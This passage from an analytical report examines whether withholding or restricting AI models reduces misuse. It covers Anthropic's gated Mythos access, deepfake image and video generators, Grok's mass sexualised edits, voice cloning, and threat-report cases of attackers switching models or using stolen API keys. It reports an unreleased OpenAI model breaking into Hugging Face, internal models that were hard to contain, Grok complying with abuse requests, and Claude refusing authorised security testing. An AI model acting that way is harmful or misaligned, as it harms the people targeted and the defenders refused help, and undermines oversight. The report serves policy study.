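The delay is shorter when a company fixes its own code. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, which is publicly available. Early access to a better model does little for volunteer maintainers unless they also have time to act on what it finds.

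Anthropic has tried to address this with $35 million in credits, announced on 21 August, for organisations that help to patch open-source software. The credits pay for Claude and not for maintainers' hours, so they help only as far as Claude can take over the checking and patching.

### How reliable the figures are

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records about five months into the project. The main page showed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

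The difference in ratings makes the figure of 10,000 serious flaws look too high, although that figure mostly covers partners' own software, which Garrity did not examine. Anthropic's reviewers also lowered many ratings. As of May, they had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and had confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as high or critical.

Garrity also doubts Anthropic's accuracy because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence because a withdrawn finding may still be real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new entry.

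Even with perfect records, we could not know how many attacks the window prevented. A patch prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw, and only on computers whose owners install it. Nobody has published a comparison of the flaws that Glasswing's members fixed with those that attackers later found using GLM-5.3 or similar models. If the two groups mostly found different flaws, the window protected fewer people than we would expect from the number of patches.

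There is also no way to observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. More maintainers could have searched their code for flaws, but attackers could have searched it too, while nearly all the flaws were still unfixed. Some of the flaws would have been fixed anyway, since public models were improving and Anthropic's announcement prompted other companies to check their software. Epoch AI thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the rise in disclosed flaws in 2026, but does not attribute the whole rise to it.

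Nor would success with software flaws, which defenders can patch, show that early access works as well for dangerous biology or voice fraud.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff did not at first know which model was responsible. They had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruding agent's actions and wanted AI models to help reconstruct what it had done.

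Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the team first used leading hosted models. The log contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account of the incident, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own computers. It helped them finish an analysis in hours that would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems. GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators because it would handle malicious material, which also makes it useful to attackers as a substitute.

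Fable's classifiers withheld an ability that Anthropic gave to Mythos users, so the case shows the drawbacks of an access list as well as those of a cautious filter. The drawbacks were probably modest for Hugging Face. The company does not say how long the failed attempts took, but it had the hardware and expertise to run a large model, and GLM-5.2 had come out only the month before. A hospital or school might have had no hosted model it could use for the task and no means to run its own.

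Other defenders had similar problems. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Anthropic's safeguards interrupted his authorised security testing in April. AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude refused to help analyse a piece of malware and referred the writer to the verification programme.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* gives similar advice. Vectra AI reports that OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme.

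Anthropic's Defense Access now covers the work that Hugging Face needed to do. But Anthropic aims to process applications in two days, and an intruder can do a lot of damage in that time, so organisations have to apply before an intrusion happens.

### Who benefits from selective access

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies with access may be able to build products that their competitors cannot match. Axios also points out that selective access lets the AI companies earn money from their most dangerous models while keeping them away from most attackers.

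This commercial interest is a good reason to want outside checks on who gets access, but it doesn't show that the restriction is unnecessary. Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview from other customers, and it later offered Mythos 5 at less than half the price. It has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects of this kind. For now, Anthropic and OpenAI decide most applications for access themselves.

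O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, objects instead that large companies can afford the contracts and compliance work that vetted access requires, but depend on open-source projects that cannot. Independent maintainers may then face attacks found with equivalent models before they can use one themselves. Anthropic's October programme partly addresses this by accepting individual maintainers, six months after the first large companies got access. Its scans and donations also helped some projects without access, though the patching figures suggest that many needed more help.

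Hosted access also depends on governments. On 12 June, the White House banned foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. According to Techzine, some but not all Glasswing members kept access to a Mythos model, and European participants were among those affected. Anthropic later restored both models, restoring Mythos 5 first to a set of US organisations.

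Defenders who lost their tools overnight, or whose requests a hosted model refused, have good reason to keep an open-weight model ready. In 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. A security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* called Hugging Face's choice of one "ironic given where many cyber threats originate". But Hugging Face ran the model on its own computers, so it sent no data to China. One company's emergency decision can't show how many defenders have moved to Chinese models because of restrictions. Some would choose those models anyway for their price and the freedom to modify them.

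The best defence of the policy is that it let many defenders use the model before it was available to every attacker. Anthropic said in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. If that was true, a public release in April would have let anyone willing to pay for the search find thousands of unpatched flaws. The release of Fable in June, with strict classifiers, then let most users benefit from the model in ordinary work.

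The defence is weaker for the months after June. Anthropic could have let maintainers and incident responders apply for Mythos access sooner, as OpenAI had done with its own models since February. On 21 August, Anthropic found a safer way to widen access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a suggested patch or a security alert. Customers cannot give the model instructions, so they cannot easily ask it for an attack. Such scanning products could have reached many more defenders earlier, but they would not have helped Hugging Face's team, who needed to direct an open-ended investigation.

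### Unreleased models and withheld findings

By late 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that limited release would be enough for the next models. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

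Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face intrusion supports that last point. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could delay its releases. The Axios report describes opinions, not test results, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how dangerous the models are.

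On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they were also withholding details of mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they say each company found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and that they told the US government first. They have not named the algorithms or published their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

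Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026).

Withholding a finding is different from withholding a model. Neither company can prevent another developer's model from making the same discovery, and two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that a third could. By making their announcement, they also alerted capable rivals and governments that there is something to find. But they could not have asked the world to change its cryptography without giving some reason.

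Defenders need longer for this than for an ordinary patch, because they have to replace the affected algorithms in every system that uses them. They can start without knowing the details, since the newer standards already exist. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know the details, plan to finish switching in the first half of 2027.

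## Image, voice and video generators

Image generators have a longer record than hacking models. Since 2022, some developers have offered them with strict safeguards and others with almost none.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022, OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which turned short descriptions into realistic images more consistently than earlier systems. OpenAI ran it as a hosted model, removed explicit images from the training data, and blocked requests that were explicit or named celebrities. It also checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some explicit images past these defences. But Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people.

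Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion four months later, with open weights. Its training images came from the web and included pornography. In 2023, a researcher found that they also included child sexual abuse material. The licence was almost impossible to enforce because people ran the model on their own computers. Hobbyists soon trained versions that specialised in explicit images and built simpler software around them. Stable Diffusion, rather than DALL-E 2, became the main base for sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent.

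Such images existed before 2022, but making convincing ones usually took skill and time. The main American reporting centre received 4,700 reports of child sexual exploitation involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. These reports also cover other material, such as guides to grooming children, and their number depends on how hard people look.

OpenAI's restrictions therefore seem to have kept its own product from contributing much to this abuse, but the capability soon became widely available anyway. The comparison does not show which precaution mattered most, because the two models differed in their training data, their filters and whether people could download them.

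### One filtered version between two unfiltered ones

A better comparison comes from Stability AI, which removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users complained, and the company appears to have included such images again in its next major model, SDXL, in July 2023.

Kamachee and colleagues measured the use of each model generation on Civitai, a website where people share image generators and the pictures they make with them. For each generation, they ran three searches for explicit content and added up the results. They also counted the modified versions of each model that users had labelled as explicit, and gave their ratio to other modified versions. The last row of the table is based on that ratio.

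| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Adult images in training data | Included | Filtered out | Apparently included |
| Search results for explicit content | More than 179,345 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| Modified versions labelled explicit | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Other modified versions | About 76,000 | About 900 | About 28,000 |

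Explicit use of the filtered model generation almost disappeared. The gap in search results may be larger than it looks, because Civitai shows at most 100,000 results per search. The three SDXL searches returned 300,000 results in total, so each probably reached that limit.

But people hardly used Stable Diffusion 2.x for anything. It had about 200 times fewer explicit versions than 1.x, and about 80 times fewer non-explicit ones. The ratio between the two changed much less, from 49 explicit versions per 100 others to 20. Filtering may also have caused much of the model's general unpopularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it could not make explicit content, and another complained that it was also poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the model's design or in users' tastes may have contributed.

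The figures do not show that total abuse fell. Anyone who disliked the filtered version could keep using the old one or, eight months later, move to SDXL. In the earlier formula, the switching share was probably close to 1 for people who already had version 1.x, and the substitute was just as harmful. Search results are also a poor measure of abuse, because many explicit pictures show invented people or people who consented.

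Filtering could at most have stopped the available tools from improving, as with the filtered language models discussed earlier, but Stability AI released SDXL, which gave people making abusive images a better model.

### Explicit video

Video generators reached a similar level of realism in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for each of the ten most downloaded families of open-weight video generators on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 94% of the explicit videos on Civitai made with these families.

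Wan was the most popular open video generator on Civitai and also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so that figure doesn't show that one model is responsible for nearly all the problem. The Reddit results are better evidence that some models have a special appeal for explicit content. Wan and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion together made up 86% of the results in explicit forums, compared with 40% in ordinary ones.

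*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examined abusive material rather than explicit content in general. Over 41 days in early 2026, the team collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from a section of the anonymous forum 4chan where people request them. They used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. It attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to Stable Diffusion models, including SDXL, and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. The detector can be wrong, and the team could not reliably trace partly altered photographs. Even so, models released in 2022 and 2023 were evidently still in heavy use years later.

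People who were not celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of the difference comes from the choice of site, since a leading forum in the earlier research allowed only celebrities as targets. But a single photograph is now often enough to target someone, so abusers no longer need a person with many pictures online.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that because a few models dominate, decisions by a few developers could greatly affect how easy abuse is. This is plausible, but a model's large market share doesn't show what its users would do without it. If Alibaba had never released Wan, some of its users would have turned to HunyuanVideo, which came second on 4chan with 7.3% of videos. How many depends on how much worse HunyuanVideo was for their purposes, which neither study measured.

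Alibaba had also reported filtering inappropriate material out of Wan's training data, in a single sentence without details. The contrast with Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that we can learn little about the result from a developer's statement that it filtered its data. None of the ten developers reported testing whether further training could restore a model's ability to generate explicit content. When the researchers asked all ten for more information, one replied.

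### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Websites that distribute models can also withhold them. Many of the modified versions on Civitai reproduced a particular person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) counted 34,440 models there with a celebrity tag. The tags "sex" or "sexy" appeared more than 5,000 times among them. In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new laws.

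Civitai announced the ban before removing the models, and its users organised to save them. They copied more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The uploads violated Hugging Face's rules, but some stayed up for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found them easy to locate with a public search tool.

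The 5,000 copies amount to about one for every seven of the celebrity models counted earlier. This suggests that the transfer to Hugging Face was incomplete, but not that six-sevenths of the models disappeared, because the two counts use different definitions and people may have saved other models elsewhere. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the explicit models shared on 4chan through one archive had been deleted from their original host at least once and could still be downloaded. That sample contains only models that survived, because nobody shares a link to one that is gone. Neither figure measures how many people stopped making abusive images because their usual source had closed.

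MrDeepfakes, a large site for sharing fake sexual videos, also closed that month, on 5 May 2025, after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish such material. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for displacement in posts on three other forums. For each forum, they used a combination of sections on other kinds of pornography to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without the two events.

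| Forum section | Average weekly posts above the estimate |
|---|---|
| 4chan, requests | 3,294 |
| Website A, fakes and AI | 737 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 |

In each case, the deepfake section differed more from its estimate than any comparison section did. The closure and the new law did not suppress activity on these forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity moved there from elsewhere.

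Some of the increase must have had other causes. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 130 a week, so its former users are unlikely to account for all of the growth on Website A, let alone on 4chan. The rise on Website A also began in March, before either event. AI generators were improving at the time, which would increase posts in the deepfake sections but not in the others. Because the study did not add up activity across all sites, including the one that closed, it doesn't show whether total abuse rose or fell.

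### Grok

The clearest case of a developer making misuse easier came in the winter of 2025–26. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. Anyone could reply to a photograph there and ask Grok to edit it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest in these edits surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and many users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs.

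*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine, and estimates that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included people in swimwear. It estimated that just over three million images were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children.

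xAI limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, after which the number of images fell sharply. Six days later it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing for everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

These limits greatly reduced the abuse on X but did not end it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) draws on a roughly random sample of Grok's public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. An AI model screened the 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image, and a person checked those it flagged. In 1,526 of them, or about 3%, Grok had complied with a request for a sexualised image of a real person. For early January, Conger and colleagues had estimated at least 41% of images. The two studies used different definitions,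 but that probably explains only part of the gap.

A few persistent users were responsible for much of the remaining abuse. Nine of the 839 accounts produced a fifth of the 1,526 cases. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* also found that prolific posters produced a substantial share of the abuse on 7 January, before the limits. Without the same measurement from both periods, we can't tell whether abuse became more concentrated, as it would have if the limits had mainly driven away casual users.

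### Where Grok's users went

Nobody has published a count of how many people moved to another service after the limits. The easiest move was within xAI's own products. Conger and colleagues noted in late January that the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* described a WIRED magazine investigation that found explicit images of celebrities among Grok's public creations. A count of images on X would miss both the private images and these public ones.

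Users could also turn to websites built for the purpose. Patane, in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, found X users asking Grok which service had produced an altered image or which was best, and Grok answered with links. Some may have been looking for a replacement, but Patane could not tell whether they were instead advertising the services. He had also found about 45,000 probably fake accounts on X promoting one of these services.

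The market for such services was large enough to absorb people leaving Grok. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 websites that could undress people in photographs, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. About 1.3 million visits came from X. Before the Grok episode, Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* had counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The two totals cover different sites, and the first counts visitors while the second counts visits, so the difference between them is not evidence of an influx from Grok. Researchers could get a much better idea of whether there was one by comparing traffic to the same sites in December, early January and February.

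The surge is better evidence about switching than anything recorded after it. Websites that undressed people in photographs were already popular in December 2025, so nearly everyone who used Grok this way could have used one of them, but most apparently had not. Fortune (2026) reported one researcher's 24-hour count, in which Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour and the five other leading sites averaged 79 each. The lower figure may miss images that people made and never posted, but Grok's output also rose fourteenfold within days. A free tool on a site people already used, together with Musk's publicity, caused a great deal of abuse that existing substitutes had not.

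This suggests that many of these users would not have gone elsewhere if Grok had refused them from the start. Refusing them later may work less well, because some had already learned what such tools can do and may have wanted more. Some of Grok's images were milder than those made by the specialist sites, so a user who did switch might have caused more harm per image.

Other large companies had no comparable public episode. The Centre for Information Resilience points out that ChatGPT and Google's Nano Banana, which had basic safeguards, were far less visibly abused. This is partly because their users mostly make images in private. Still, xAI hosted Grok and could restrict it within days once it chose to.

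### Voice Engine

OpenAI was more cautious with speech. Its Voice Engine, developed in 2022, can imitate a person from a 15-second recording. In 2024 OpenAI chose to "preview but not widely release" this ability, according to Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now*. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that the same technology had powered ChatGPT's spoken answers since September 2023, using only voices recorded by professional actors. OpenAI later did the same with GPT-4o's preset voices.

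Voice Engine had substitutes before OpenAI announced its decision to withhold the model, whereas the closest substitute for DALL-E 2 appeared four months after it. BTW Media pointed out at the time that voice cloning was not new and that people could already download open-source models for it. Fraudsters already using one would have lost little from OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI's decision could still have prevented misuse by people who had never looked for a cloning program. ChatGPT had a far larger audience than specialist voice software, and when Grok, another popular product, later added an ability that obscure websites already offered, much misuse followed. The comparison is imperfect because making an abusive image with Grok took one public reply, whereas telephone fraud also requires a victim's number, a recording of someone the victim trusts and a convincing story. Easier cloning removes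 only part of that work. Nobody has measured how much voice fraud the decision prevented, if any.

The decision also had drawbacks for legitimate users. According to Speech Technology, the uses OpenAI had in mind included reading aloud, translation and helping people who have difficulty speaking. Preset voices serve many of these purposes, but they cannot recreate the original voice of someone who has lost their speech.

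### Whether the cat is out of the bag

People who oppose safeguards on new image and video models often argue that one company's restraint achieves nothing, because unsafe models are already available and nobody can recall them. Kamachee and colleagues reply that this ignores how much small obstacles deter people. Many of those who make fake sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, and they may not bother if they have to find, install and adjust a model.

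Their main evidence comes from online piracy. Studies found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though people could still find pirated copies with some effort. The comparison may overstate how well safeguards work, because a person who can't easily find a pirated film can buy the same film, whereas someone who wants a fake sexual image of a classmate has no legitimate alternative. The Grok surge supports the argument about obstacles more directly, since it involved the same kind of abuse.

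A harder objection is that unskilled users no longer have to install anything. Of the 181 websites the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found, 163 were accessible from the United Kingdom, and only two of those checked that users were adults. On 4chan, people who lack the skill to make an image ask someone who has it. A small group fulfils these requests, and the most active made 780 of the items Cui and colleagues collected. When one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones, an obstacle that stops only the unskilled prevents less than the number of people it stops suggests.

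Obstacles therefore have to apply to the ready-made services as well as the underlying models. Search engines could hide the websites, but the ten most visited got only 25% of their traffic from search results and 52% from people who went straight to the address. App stores could refuse the apps. In March 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could easily find such apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but in June they could not easily find them with the same searches. It is unknown how many users gave up as a result and how many opened a website instead.

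The claim that a capability is already widely available also fits some models better than others. By 2025, another unfiltered generator of still images added little to what abusers already had, but the first open-weight models that could turn a photograph into realistic video added much more.

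## Which models hackers and fraudsters use

AI companies publish threat reports about the hackers, fraudsters and propagandists they catch. These reports are the most direct evidence of whether misusers switch models, because they sometimes record which other models a person used or what the person did after a ban.

### What a provider can see

A company can see misuse only on its own platform, and it learns most about the misusers it catches. Suppose 1,000 hackers use a hosted model and another 1,000 run open-weight models on their own computers. If the company catches 30% of the hackers on its platform, it counts 300. If 400 of the hackers on its platform then switch to open models, its count falls to 180, although as many people are hacking as before. If nobody switches but the company's detection rate rises to 60%, its count doubles to 600.

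Companies also choose which cases to publish. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that the cases were picked for being the most notable and novel, not typical. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They chose accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which probably favours heavy users. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second, but they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

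Of these 832 people, 69% used Claude to develop tools for an attack, mostly malicious software, and only 6.5% used it to move through a network they had already entered. Many models can write programs, so the first group should find a substitute for Claude more easily than the second.

### Several models at once

Some people who misuse one company's model already have another to turn to. The hacker in Addis Ababa described earlier used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report describes Chinese-language accounts that assisted phishing and malware campaigns and asked ChatGPT how DeepSeek's model could automate more of the work. A month later, Google reported that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used malware in Ukraine that got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight model. Google's report also describes experimental malware that used Google's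 own model, Gemini.

Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to write software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The researcher also connected the software to a model running on an internal network, where no AI company could cut it off. That model was evidently not good enough to replace Claude as a programmer, or the researcher would have had little reason to risk using Claude. But it could do other parts of the work, and a ban from Claude would not affect those.

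An attacker can therefore use a second model alongside the first rather than as a substitute for it, as in the attacks that divide a task between two models. To learn whether the second model is a substitute, we need to know what the attacker does after losing access to the first.

### After a ban

In one of Anthropic's most serious cases, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant stopped the programming help but not the surveillance. Similarly, a group developing guided weapons in Yemen had built simulation software that worked without Claude before Anthropic closed its accounts.

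Other people return to the same company. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, and Anthropic expects whoever ran the operation to open more. After OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about banned users returning to OpenAI's platform, Anthropic investigated and found someone in Kenya using Claude to write batches of 50 posts that imitated spontaneous public opinion. The Kenyan case shows that the same operation can use two companies' models, but Anthropic does not say whether the person turned to Claude because of OpenAI's ban or had been using both all along.

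A company can recognise a banned user who returns, but it usually cannot see one who has switched to a model on a private computer. These cases are therefore weak evidence that banned users mostly want their old model back. OpenAI's tip is valuable because it let investigators see activity on two platforms.

A user who is refused can also stay with the same model and change tactics. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, which could have led the security forces to act against those people. Claude refused, and the propagandist turned to claims attributed to anonymous sources.

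### Underground AI services

Criminals who do not want to run a model themselves can buy access to one. WormGPT, advertised on hacking forums in 2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 much weaker than ChatGPT. *Malla* (Lin, Cui et al., 2024), the first systematic study of such services, examined 212 of them and identified eight underlying models. Some services ran open-weight models without safeguards, while others gave customers access to mainstream models from companies such as OpenAI.

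In June 2025, criminal services were still using both closed and open-weight models. That month, the security firm Cato Networks reported on two newer services that used the WormGPT name. One relied on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Two services are far too few to estimate how many use each kind of model, and sellers have good reason to present another company's model as their own.

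Hackers can now download free software, known as an agentic framework, that directs a model through the stages of an attack, so they need a capable model more than a chatbot made for criminals. A large market has also developed in stolen access to the leading hosted models.

### Stolen and resold access

Companies that build products on a hosted model connect to it with an API key, a secret code that the provider also uses to bill them. According to Anthropic, thieves sell stolen keys through brokers to unofficial resellers, who use each key until it stops working and then replace it. Some hackers use stolen keys directly. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties and related organisations, using only stolen keys for model access, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's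 key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

This trade is evidence that attackers still need hosted models even though free ones are available. If an open-weight model had served these people equally well, they would have had less reason to steal or buy access to Claude. But they may not have chosen Claude for its quality alone. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives an attacker computing power at someone else's expense and makes the activity look like the key owner's. Running a large open-weight model takes expensive hardware or a paid account with a hosting company. Some of the resellers' customers may also be ordinary users looking for a discount, or people in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

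Sellers also exploit the demand for Claude. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered cheap access to it but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic accounts. If customers did not notice the switch, the other model was adequate for what they were doing.

*AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes Anthropic's accusation that two Chinese companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own. Anthropic competes with both companies. If the accusation is true, some people who appeared to have switched to a Chinese model were still using an American one. Anthropic also says that people affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training Qwen. Stricter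 account checks might therefore delay the next open-weight substitute as well as inconvenience hackers.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns Claude models that anyone could pay for, so it tells us more about safeguards and account checks than about withheld models. In one exception, a Russian-speaking criminal who had stolen keys for several companies' models tried more than a dozen routes to a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The criminal attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. They evidently did not consider the models they could already use equivalent to the unreleased one, although those models were good enough for further attacks on other targets.

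Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic published involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that case was about copying a model's answers. Stronger safeguards and restricted access may have kept misusers out. But Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months the cases cover, and some misusers may have found older models good enough or escaped detection.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

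On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the agency said attackers were combining agentic frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". It did not say how many attackers used each. Its account supports both sides of the argument, because some attackers found open models good enough while others paid for illicit access to hosted ones.

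GLM-5.3, the open-weight model close to Mythos Preview, is a doubtful explanation for the attacks, although the release of its weights in late August seems to fit the timing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. According to Johnson, an analyst from the security firm CrowdStrike said at a hacker conference that month that many groups did well enough with older models such as DeepSeek's. In an attack on a health care organisation in Argentina, a hacker gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and it broke in after 90 minutes.

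New frameworks may have mattered more than new models. ARTEX, the framework that the NCSC said was attracting most attention, came out in July as a free tool for testing a company's own defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that criminals were abusing it within weeks, and that it disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub on 8 October. A search of the web up to 24 November found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, 90% of which first appeared after the removal, so removing the original copy did not stop people from getting the software. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers, and publicity about the tool may have attracted many of the other users.

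On 5 December, the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a broader warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" is now the US government's term for AI. The warning describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement around the world, but gives no count of incidents. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

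More attacks with AI need not mean more attacks overall, because hackers may be automating work they used to do by hand. On 3 November, British officials said experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws being found (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By 1 December, some firms could not keep up with a rise in attacks, Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, though others disagreed. Total attacks probably increased, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much.

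The autumn attacks are also weak evidence about whether Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos, because the attackers the NCSC described did not need the model's ability to exploit newly discovered flaws.

### Differences between misusers

Groups working for states can switch models most easily. They can afford to run open-weight models, and some already do. Yet the operator of a Russian espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations used Claude at every stage, including to rebuild malicious software whenever security products detected it. Using Claude exposed the campaign to an American company, so it must have saved the operator a good deal of effort. Losing access to Claude would probably slow such a group down but not stop it.

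Organised criminals seem to switch easily between accounts and providers, because one theft can give them keys to several companies' models. Identity checks are less effective against people who steal access from others. These thieves have more trouble getting access to a model that few organisations can use, as the failed search for an unreleased Claude model shows.

A free framework and a cheap model may now be enough for a moderately skilled person to break into company websites. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who reportedly used AI agents to break into more than 100 of them. As in the Addis Ababa case, withholding only the best models does little against this kind of hacking.

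Threat reports are least informative about opportunists because they collect notable cases, and someone who asks a chatbot for help with a scam, is refused and gives up is unlikely to be included. The surge in abusive images on Grok is better evidence about such people, and it suggests that many of them never look for another tool when one refuses.

### Separating displacement from growth

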